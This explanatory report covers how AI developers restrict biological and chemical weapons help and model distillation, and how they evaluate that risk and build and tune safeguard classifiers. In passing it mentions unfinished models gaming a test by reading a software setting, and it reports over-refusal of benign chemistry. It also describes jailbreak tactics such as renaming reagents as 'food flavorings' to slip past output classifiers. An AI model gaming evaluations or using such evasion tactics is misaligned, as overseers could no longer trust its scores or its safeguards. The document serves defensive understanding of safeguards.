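# How AI developers restrict dangerous biology and chemistry help and the distillation of their models

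## What do these restrictions cover, and why were they introduced?

Companies that sell access to advanced AI models limit the help those models give in a few fields, including biology and chemistry, where it could contribute to mass harm. Much of the knowledge a model uses to help a laboratory design a gene therapy could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The companies also try to stop outsiders from using a model's answers to train a rival model. Both restrictions depend on running the model on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control, so that the developer can check each request users send over the internet.

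Claude Fable 5 illustrates how far the restrictions now reach. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, released it to the public in June 2026 with automated checks for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model. On the same day, it gave a small group of organisations that defend critical software access to Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model without some of the checks. Their version had the cybersecurity checks lifted. Anthropic planned a separate programme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry checks but keep the cybersecurity ones. Later versions keep this arrangement. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes that model and Fable 5.2, both from late 2026, as the same underlying model, and attributes any difference in their scores to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. On one test of scientific research, Fable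 scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%.

Anthropic justifies the checks in terms of uplift, the ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model beyond what other sources would give them. Someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol gains none, since any chemistry textbook has it. A model that can work out why a particular experiment failed offers more than a textbook does. Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it can be used for both good and harm. Anthropic gives the example of adeno-associated viruses, which do not cause disease and are used to carry gene therapies into cells. It asked its models to predict which genetic changes would still let the virus's outer shell assemble, using unpublished data from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at the task without being explicitly trained for it. Anthropic notes that shell assembly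 is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the result is an early sign and is far from showing that a model can design a virus.

The other restriction concerns distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. A firm might have a large model solve a hundred thousand school algebra problems and then train a small model on the solutions. It can collect the solutions automatically through an API, which lets software send requests to a hosted model. The firm may also want the large model's reasoning trace, the text it produces while working towards an answer, but developers often hide this text or show only a summary.

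Anthropic reports large-scale attempts to distill Claude in order to train competing models in authoritarian countries, and argues that the resulting copies could reach the public without appropriate safeguards. The concern is greatest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), releasing a model's weights may allow people to remove any safeguards that came with it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in preventing distillation, though the safety argument can still be sound. In the system card for the two models, the technical document that accompanied their launch, Anthropic (2026) notes that its terms of service already forbid using Claude to develop competing models.

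### One request through the layers of control

If a doctoral student asks a hosted model how to increase her lab's yield of a gene-therapy virus, several controls affect whether she gets an answer, and each relies on different information.

Developers train models to decline dangerous requests or answer them only in part. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports scores for this safeguard alone, on test requests from synthetic data, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the safeguards) and real use. Astra's score for safe responses to the most severe biology requests was 0.998, against 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On dual-use requests it was 0.970, against 0.911. However, the share of benign requests that the model wrongly refused rose from about 1% to about 2%. Training takes effect as the model writes its reply, so unlike later controls, it can shape the answer, for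 example by explaining the general biology to a student while leaving out a risky step. Its weakness is that users can talk the model into setting its safeguards aside, using prompts called jailbreaks, and the model has no independent way to check whether a user's story is true.

For that reason developers add a classifier, a separate automated system that reads requests or answers and flags those in a restricted category. OpenAI trains its model's refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together. Its monitor first uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations on a sensitive topic. A slower reasoning model then places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it ranks as high risk. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI also tracks patterns in the model's internal activity, which can give warning before the model writes harmful text, and the system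 pauses the reply while another check runs.

Classifiers also check material the user didn't type. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks on Fable extend to files, web search results, stored memory and content from connected services. A scientific paper the student uploads could therefore trigger a block even if her question is harmless. The classifier lacks reliable information about who she is and why she is asking.

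Once a classifier flags the request, the developer can refuse it or use fallback, which passes the request to a less capable model. The student would see a notice and an answer from one of Anthropic's Opus models, the class below Mythos, though the Opus model has its own safeguards and may also refuse. Fallback is meant to withhold only the stronger model's additional ability, and Anthropic considers it far better for the user than a refusal. At launch, fewer than 5% of Fable sessions involved fallback, but that average covers all users and is a poor guide to how often a virologist would encounter it. If software sends a flagged request to Fable through the API, it gets a block with a stated reason unless its developer has set up fallback.

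Account checks use a user's identity and history, which no single conversation contains. Before the request arrives, the developer may have vetted the student's institution and lifted some restrictions for it. Afterwards, if her requests are flagged repeatedly, that can count against her. OpenAI sends accounts that exceed risk thresholds to deeper automated review and, in some cases, to human reviewers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company trained Astra with an adjustable refusal boundary, so that the model can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

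The slowest control is the later review of stored traffic. Anthropic introduced a rule with Fable 5 that requires 30-day retention of all traffic on Mythos-class models by default, and it says that it will not train new models on the data. Stored traffic lets the company look for attacks that it could not recognise from a single request, including attacks spread over many requests, and for legitimate requests that the classifiers blocked by mistake. The review can take as much time and computing power as necessary because no user is waiting, but it cannot stop an answer that the user has already received.

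### The thresholds that trigger safeguards

Developers tie their strongest safeguards to written levels of capability. Anthropic sets two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has levels named High and Critical. Google has a Critical Capability Level named "CBRN uplift level 1" (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). In April 2026 it added a lower Tracked Capability Level.

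| Level | What the model can do | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and deploy weapons with catastrophic potential | Runs real-time classifiers, controls exemptions, pays for reports of jailbreaks, guards the weights against theft |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Substitute for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to novel weapons of this kind | Is still developing its protections |
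| OpenAI, High | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Puts strong security and misuse safeguards in place before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the making of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention | Halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google, Tracked Capability Level | Give actors with low to medium resources uplift that creates a material risk of significant, though not severe, harm | Applies proportionate mitigations and assesses the remaining risk |
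| Google, uplift level 1 | Give the same actors uplift that adds expected harm at a severe scale | Also prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |

CB-1 and High cover nearly the same situation, in which a person with modest training seeks a known weapon. CB-2 and Critical concern weapons that do not yet exist. OpenAI says High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. Google's two levels differ in the scale of the harm, and neither is specific to an expert with a novel agent.

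The companies also use different baselines, with OpenAI measuring help against the tools available in 2021 and Google against a world without generative AI. Under both definitions, a model can reach the threshold even when a competitor's chatbot already offers the same help. Google considers competitors' models later, when it decides whether to release its own. If similar models are already public with few safeguards, it may judge that releasing its own adds little risk.

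Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judges that it falls short of CB-2, but calls this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It had revised the CB-2 threshold on 26 May 2026, about two weeks before the launch. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' terms, records that the earlier text described help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and that the new text requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. Yet it also says that Mythos 5 can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially raise their chances of success. Under the earlier wording, it would have been much harder to conclude that a model with these abilities falls short of CB-2.

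### From narrow to wide blocking

The layered design predates the models that now need it. In October 2024, Anthropic published a plan for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, according to the history of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). The plan combined access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring after the fact, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. Anthropic put ASL-3 protections into effect in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It was uncertain at the time whether the model had reached the relevant threshold, according to the news site gentic.news. The classifiers of this period blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons.

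Soon afterwards, in July 2025, OpenAI applied its High label for biology for the first time, to ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and run code on a user's behalf. The company had already announced that it expected coming models to reach that level. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose the label as a precaution. OpenAI did the same for the reasoning model in GPT-5.

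The blocking of 2026 is much broader. Anthropic said it no longer trusted the narrow selection because well-resourced malicious actors might seek help with highly risky research and because models had become better at real scientific tasks. It therefore made Fable 5 fall back on most biology and chemistry requests, and conceded that this was broader than it would like. Anthropic revised the biology classifier in August 2026, but the checks still catch a large fraction of dual-use questions in virology, toxicology, and drug and molecular design, and the company advises against using Fable for professional biology research. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra High, but below Critical, in biology. Its monitor for the model likewise restricts help such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus, with some allowance for vetted users.

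In all three episodes, the developer acted before it was sure that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. The thresholds have worked more as warnings than as switches, and a judgement that a model has not crossed one has not reliably predicted what the developer will block.

### Why distillation needs a different defence

In biology and chemistry, one good answer may be enough to cause harm if it reaches the wrong person, and the developer cannot take it back. This is the main argument for judging the content of every request as it arrives, and for blocking widely. OpenAI is less concerned about a single response that slips past one layer of safeguards, because it expects an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over several steps, and it relies on refusals, blocks and bans to slow that process. Even so, the harm would come from a fairly small number of answers on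 a recognisable subject.

In distillation, a rival model learns almost nothing from one solved algebra problem but may learn a good deal from a hundred thousand, and each request looks like homework. A classifier that reads the requests one at a time may find nothing to flag, so the developer has to look at how many arrive, in what pattern and from which accounts. Distillation restrictions therefore rely far more on account checks and stored traffic than biology restrictions do. Requests for the model's hidden reasoning are an exception because their wording can identify them, and Anthropic now blocks them outright, with no fallback to a weaker model.

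## How much could an unrestricted model help someone make a biological or chemical weapon?

The biology and chemistry restrictions make sense only if a model without them would give real help to someone trying to make a weapon. Nobody can test this directly, so developers and outside researchers use substitute tests. They usually run these with the classifiers switched off, or on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse.

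The cheapest substitute is a knowledge test, a set of written questions that the model answers alone. Developers can repeat it on every new model, but it doesn't show whether a person could use the answers. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to plan an attack with the model's help and then rate how useful it was, so the result depends heavily on their judgement. In a tabletop exercise, teams work on a planning problem under a deadline and independent experts grade their plans, but nobody carries them out. Only a laboratory trial shows whether people can do the physical work, but these trials take months, and AI companies have often replaced the models by the time the results come out.

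### Written tests

OpenAI suspects that one of the main obstacles for novices is a lack of practical laboratory skill, especially the tacit knowledge that people learn at the bench and rarely write down. It therefore gave GPT-6 Astra four tests of this knowledge and compared the model's scores with thresholds based on human experts' performance.

| Test | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct | OpenAI's threshold |
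|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Correcting errors in published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. The adjusted score is a very cautious upper limit on the model's ability, since a model that refused every question would score 100%. Astra passes the tacit-knowledge threshold only with this adjustment. OpenAI suspects that this test and the one on unpublished protocols are close to saturation, the point where a test can no longer distinguish between strong models.

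The virology questions come from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. SecureBio gave them to 36 virologists, who scored 22.1% on average. Anthropic uses the same test, and its models' scores have hardly changed during 2026: 57% for Claude Mythos Preview in April, 56% for Mythos 5 in June and 58% for Mythos 5.1 in September. SecureBio also ran its own tests on Astra before release. Astra got the highest virology score SecureBio had seen, but did no better than its predecessor on two other knowledge tests. The best models have scored well above the expert average for some time, so these tests now show little about how they differ.

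OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology on this evidence, as a precaution, and adds that laboratory studies may eventually change its mind.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Everyone took the same four-hour course on using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

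The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus of the type that carries gene therapies, and measure RNA. Each task came with a goal and no instructions. Participants chose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

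The main measure was how many people completed the three middle tasks. Four of the 77 people in the model group did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead. The data are compatible with anything from the models cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would finish. They calculated afterwards that, with so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

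The model group seemed to make more partial progress. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis added afterwards, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that these models did not transform what novices could do, though it only weakly supports the conclusion that they made no difference.

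Records of how people used the models help explain the result. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often supplied wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a bad answer or ask a good follow-up question. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, the model users' trust in the models fell, while people in the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

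Models of that period already outperformed experts on written biology tests, and the researchers had chosen these models for their scores. Very few novices may finish the work even when a model scores high on a knowledge test, which weakens the case for inferring real uplift from OpenAI's table.

The trial is a poor guide to late 2026, however. For most of it, the best models available were from the Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI o3 generation, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. If wrong DNA sequences were holding participants back, a model that makes fewer such errors could change the result even with the same participants. Experts could also catch and work around errors more easily than novices. But a real project would have been harder than the trial, which left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory and simplified some tasks. Hong and colleagues warn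 against using their figures as an estimate of worst-case risk.

### Experts working with Claude Mythos

Anthropic has treated Mythos 5 and 5.1 as having reached CB-1, its threshold for significant help with known weapons, though it isn't sure they have. Mythos 5.2 stayed in the same category. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 explains that, given the model's strength, the company would need compelling evidence to rule CB-1 out. Anthropic puts the weaker Opus 5 in the same category. It has been harder to determine whether a model reaches CB-2, which means it could replace the rare expertise that novel weapons require. Anthropic investigated this mainly with people who already had scientific training.

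In a tabletop exercise for Mythos 5, six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in language models for 16 hours on a plan to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were general microbiologists and three specialized in plant disease. Two of the generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic regards this as its strongest sign of CB-2 capability. However, every team had the model, so the exercise didn't measure how much time it saved.

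Anthropic repeated the exercise with the next version, Mythos 5.1, using two specialist teams and three generalist ones. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), the specialists did slightly better this time, but graders still could not reliably tell specialist submissions from generalist ones, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the model helps generalists close most of the gap with specialists, who still do better because they notice technical details that it misses. Mythos 5.1 is, if anything, slightly stronger than Mythos 5, so the reversal probably has more to do with the small number of teams than with the model.

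For Mythos 5.2, the participants had new problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results from Anthropic's system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Yet a team with expertise in these viruses wrote the highest-rated report, and no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Most participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, which is plausible but doesn't mean their plans would work.

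To test directly whether Mythos 5 could help plan an attack, Anthropic asked five teams of three to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Each team had a biologist, a person with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Specialists who red-teamed the model called it the strongest they had evaluated, and several said it did work they would otherwise have taken to a consultant. They also found that it produced over-optimistic plans, retracted them when questioned, and sometimes carried out a plan after identifying a flaw in it.

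The red-teamers rated the uplift from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 3 is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist and 4 to consulting a world-leading one. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Those who had also tested the earlier version rated the new one no higher. No expert has yet given a Claude model a 4. Anthropic also asked some of its science fellows, who were not weapons specialists, to try designing a harmful agent. The model did much of the design work, but reviewers judged the plans only marginally feasible, and the fellows found they needed their own subject knowledge to get useful answers.

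### Predicting which viral shells will assemble

In Anthropic's viral-shell test with Dyno Therapeutics, the model receives 1,000 unpublished variants of the shell protein and estimates how likely each is to assemble correctly. It has no internet access and submits its predictions once, without feedback. A gene-therapy company could use good predictions to discard variants likely to fail before paying for experiments, and someone with harmful aims could save money the same way.

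In some versions of the test, Anthropic supplied training data from a different variety of the virus, which could easily mislead a model that relied on it too much. Opus 4.8 and several other earlier models did worse with this data than with none, while Mythos 5's score held steady. Mythos 5.1 also did well, though it scored slightly below Opus 5 in those conditions. Anthropic interpreted Mythos 5's steady score as a sign of better scientific judgement. That matters for CB-2 because the company's case that the model falls short of it depends partly on poor judgement in longer projects.

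Developers use different thresholds to judge how alarming the scores are. Anthropic calls a result notable if the model, by reasoning alone, beats a simple use of ESM-2, an older and freely available protein model. Every Claude model since Sonnet 4.6 has done so. OpenAI uses a different version of the test, also from Dyno, in which the model sees 5,000 labelled examples and then ranks 1,100 new ones. A perfect ranking scores 1. Astra scored 0.528, which is below OpenAI's provisional threshold of 0.600 but well above ESM-2's score of 0.288, so it would have counted as notable under a rule like Anthropic's. Neither company has measured how accurate the predictions would need to be before they helped someone build a weapon.

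OpenAI also introduced three tests based on unpublished experiments. They cover the effects of changes to a human protein, the entry of viruses into animal cells, and the evolution of a virus that infects bacteria. Astra missed the threshold on all three, even in a helpful-only version. Its best score on the human protein test was 0.40, compared with 0.30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI concluded that Astra is below its Critical level. It admits that the thresholds were difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

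OpenAI and Anthropic reach similar conclusions from different evidence. OpenAI lists creative thinking among the obstacles to making a novel weapon, but its tests for the Critical level all measure biological prediction or design. Anthropic's models do very well on comparable tests, and the company relies instead on expert reports that the models have few new ideas and plan badly.

### How secure is the finding on novel weapons?

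Anthropic places Mythos 5 just below the CB-2 threshold and thinks it may already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas. The model fell short because it rarely produced an approach that reviewers considered new, although it recombined published knowledge well, and because it tended to extend whatever plan the user proposed without challenging it. Anthropic could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory.

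The company was least confident about well-resourced attackers. It believed a state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining the unrestricted model, for example by stealing its weights, but it saw no sign that such states were making this a priority. It judged the catastrophic risk from novel weapons to be higher than for any earlier model but still low, and it considered this estimate very uncertain.

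For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic kept the original two objections and added two more. The model sometimes misrepresented published findings, and it gave estimates and laboratory plans with unwarranted confidence. However, the weaknesses change from one model to the next. In June, red-teamers complained that Mythos 5 invented citations, but by September Mythos 5.1 almost never did. Anthropic also suspects that the helpful-only version it gave to the red-teamers was somewhat worse in these respects than the finished model. If so, the red-teamers tested a weaker assistant than an attacker with the finished model would have, and Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence.

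Critics outside the company have accepted the conclusion on Mythos 5.1 but object that little evidence supports it. The finding depends mainly on the opinions of a few people. Only three experts rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two rated it the same as Mythos 5, at about the level of a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0, meaning it was no more useful than a textbook or a simple web search. With so few experts, replacing one could change the overall result.

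There is less evidence on chemistry than on biology. Hong and colleagues studied only biology. OpenAI gives priority to biological tests because it expects biological threats to be more severe, and it uses the results to classify chemistry as well. Anthropic's automated tests for the two thresholds are also all biological, but it did run a trial on novel chemical agents for Mythos 5, in which seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. Those with the model received significant uplift, and their plans looked plausible on paper but ran into physical and scaling problems that the model could not solve. The experts who red-teamed chemistry for Mythos 5 rated its help at or near specialist level, above the median rating in biology.

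Another objection is that Anthropic may not have pushed its models hard enough. In a test of designing RNA sequences, Anthropic compares them with 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. The people had two or three hours, while the models had two hours of computing and a limit of one million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Critics estimate that the people had two to ten times the models' resources. Even so, Mythos 5.1 scored above the 90th percentile of the human participants at predicting how sequences would perform, and one of its eight attempts beat the best person. When Anthropic allowed 24 hours and two million tokens, and supplied reports from earlier attempts, the model improved on every measure. The earlier reports may account for much of the gain, but the result suggests that the standard test underestimates what a patient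 user could obtain.

Tests can also mislead in less predictable ways. When OpenAI retired one of its older protein tests, it disclosed that some unfinished versions of its model had used the name of a setting in the test software to work out how many correct answers to expect.

No one outside Anthropic has published a check of the CB-2 finding for Mythos 5.1. Dyno scored the sequence designs and independent experts graded the tabletop exercise, but Anthropic drew the conclusion itself. It has allowed more outside scrutiny of its models' ability to automate AI research. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this ability in Mythos 5.2 before its release and published its own conclusions, although Anthropic could review and edit the text. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to Astra, including a helpful-only version, for biology testing. SecureBio has also reviewed one of Anthropic's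 risk reports, the periodic documents in which the company assesses the danger from all its models together. Its review describes how an outside assessor could reach public conclusions with access to the company's unpublished data and answers to follow-up questions. Critics want this kind of assessment for each major release.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, and thinks such a modest improvement is unlikely to have pushed it past that threshold. He objects that Anthropic has never said what result would count as crossing it. Each model scores somewhat higher than the last, and the company decides whether the increase is enough. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, and doubts that this method will detect the change in advance. The tabletop results give his worry some support, because a few teams with a fixed number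 of hours are unlikely to discover the best way to use a new model.

Mowshowitz is less worried that a company will ignore an obvious danger because the model has not formally crossed a threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he predicts that a leading developer would treat such a model as if it had crossed the threshold, and would adjust the threshold if a harmless model crossed it. Anthropic's wide blocking on Fable 5, despite its finding on CB-2, fits the first prediction.

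## How does a developer decide which biology and chemistry requests to block?

The evidence on how much a model could help someone make a weapon is uncertain, but a hosted model still has to answer or decline each request within seconds. A classifier scores each request without an employee reading it first, and if the score passes a threshold, the developer's software blocks the request or sends it to a weaker model. The developer makes the important choices beforehand, when it writes the rules, picks the classifier's training examples and sets the threshold.

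### From written rules to a trained classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic builds these systems, starting with a classifier constitution, a set of written rules on which content to flag and which to let through. (Anthropic also uses the word "constitution" for a separate document about how Claude should behave.) One of the paper's constitutions dealt only with chemical weapons. Its list of harmful content covered obtaining, making, formulating and delivering the chemicals in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and evading the controls on buying them. Its list of harmless content was much longer and included the chemistry of cooking, soap, batteries and wastewater treatment. That list also included crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID, because this classifier only had to detect chemical weapons content.

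The researchers turned the rules into labelled examples to train the classifier. They asked a helpful-only model to write requests in every category and answer them, then removed any refusals. They made more examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and inserting them into known jailbreaks, so that the classifier could learn that a forbidden request is still forbidden in French or inside role-play. They also added ordinary harmless conversations collected from contractors rather than users.

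When Sharma and colleagues left out the training examples written from the harmless half of the constitution, the classifier became much worse at catching attacks. A classifier that can't tell a question about pesticides from one about nerve agents gives both a high score. The developer then has to raise the threshold to avoid blocking farmers, and more of the dangerous requests get through. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a classifier with public weights, was also trained on examples generated from a constitution. Of its roughly 1.26 million examples, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a forbidden topic, and 17% are ordinary harmless requests.

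Anthropic's 2025 system had two classifiers, one that judged requests and one that checked answers. The researchers also trained the first to block any attempt to agree on a code or cipher with the model, whatever the content, because a coded answer could slip past the second. That rule could also block a teacher's request for a cipher puzzle.

After each token the model wrote, the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, or p(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₖ), where t₁ to tₖ are the tokens so far and y is 1 for a harmful answer. Training penalized the classifier at every token according to how far its estimate was from the label of the whole answer. In use, the software stopped the answer as soon as an estimate passed the threshold.

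One high estimate from the output classifier is enough to stop an answer, so the researchers gradually shifted its training from scoring each estimate separately to scoring the highest estimate so far. The classifier needs to stop harmful answers early because the system can't take back words the user has already seen. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, it stopped the answer too late in about 1.2% of cases, after the model had already given harmful information.

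### Setting the threshold

A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but produces more false positives, which are legitimate requests flagged by mistake. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic first decided how many false positives to accept. In longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, the classifiers could raise the false-positive rate by at most 0.5 percentage points. For single questions, the limit was 5%. The researchers then tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits.

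Anthropic tuned an early prototype to put resisting attacks above almost everything else, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. An improved version with the same constitution refused about 1.7%. The narrower chemical-weapons version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%.

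The error rate in chemistry is much higher than the average. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of fairly easy chemistry exam questions and 26% of graduate-level ones. In a sample of 1,000 chemistry conversations with ordinary users, Claude refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of protection, which suggests that the small ones were not capable enough to assess advanced chemistry accurately. But a larger classifier costs more to run on every request, and most requests have nothing to do with chemistry.

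### Why most flagged requests are harmless

Even if a classifier is very accurate, most of the requests it flags will be harmless if harmful ones are rare. In an invented example, a company receives 100 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, so it flags 95 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. Catching the other five harmful requests would barely change the proportion of flags that are wrong.

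A second classifier can check the requests that the first one flagged. Suppose it keeps 95% of the correct flags and only 1% of the mistaken ones.

| Invented example | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 95 | About 100,000 | About 1 in 1,050 |
| After the second stage | About 90 | About 1,000 | About 1 in 12 |

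The number of harmless requests blocked falls by 99%, while the number of harmful requests missed rises from five to about ten. This works only if the two classifiers make different mistakes. If the second were nearly a copy of the first, it would flag most of the same harmless requests, and they would stay blocked.

The false positives also fall on a small group of people. If 1% of the requests in the example concerned biology and all the first-stage false positives fell among them, the classifier would flag one in ten harmless biology questions. A biologist could then rightly complain that the model was unreliable, even though the company's reported false-positive rate of 0.1% was accurate.

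### Two stages in practice

Anthropic's next version uses two stages, mainly to save money. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) first fixed a weakness in the older design, in which the input and output classifiers worked separately. An attacker could tell the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", and the output classifier would then receive only harmless-looking text about flavorings. The researchers replaced both classifiers with one exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request. It was harder to fool but cost about 50% more to run than the old pair.

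They then put another classifier in front of it, one that used less compute. This first classifier could flag requests more readily, because a flag only led to a closer look that the user didn't notice. In the first version, it passed on about 10% of traffic. It still accounted for about 77% of the system's compute because it processed all traffic.

The final version replaces it with a linear probe. While a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. For a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier needs about 8 billion,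 or roughly 20,000 times as many.

Training the probe was difficult because, as with any system that judges unfinished text, two answers can begin with the same harmless paragraph and then diverge, one into a safety lesson and the other into instructions for a weapon. If the training penalises every token equally, the probe learns to give the shared opening about a one-half probability of harm, although nothing in it is harmful. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word could not stop an answer. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

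The probe and the separate classifier also made fairly different mistakes, which makes the classifier useful as a second stage. In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. The system then adds the two scores, weighted 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and refuses if the total is too high.

Anthropic tested this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month, from December 2025 to January 2026, in a shadow deployment, where the system scores traffic without affecting what users see. Cunningham and colleagues compared it with the earlier designs, setting the computation used by the older pair of classifiers at 100.

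| System | Relative computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model, and that refusals have dropped 87% since the first generation. The saving in compute is very large, but the claim about refusals is less certain because it compares the new 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, which came from a different set of rules and a small sample. In the table, where all four systems target the same kinds of weapons, refusals fall only from 0.073% to 0.050%, or about a third. The two middle designs refused less than the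 final one. The final design's main advantages are that it needs little extra compute and, in the attacks tried so far, is harder to defeat.

Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless requests, whereas Cunningham and colleagues count all refusals. The difference is probably small because harmful requests are so rare. It matters more to scientists that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Chemists regularly encounter a system like this, even though the average user may hardly notice it.

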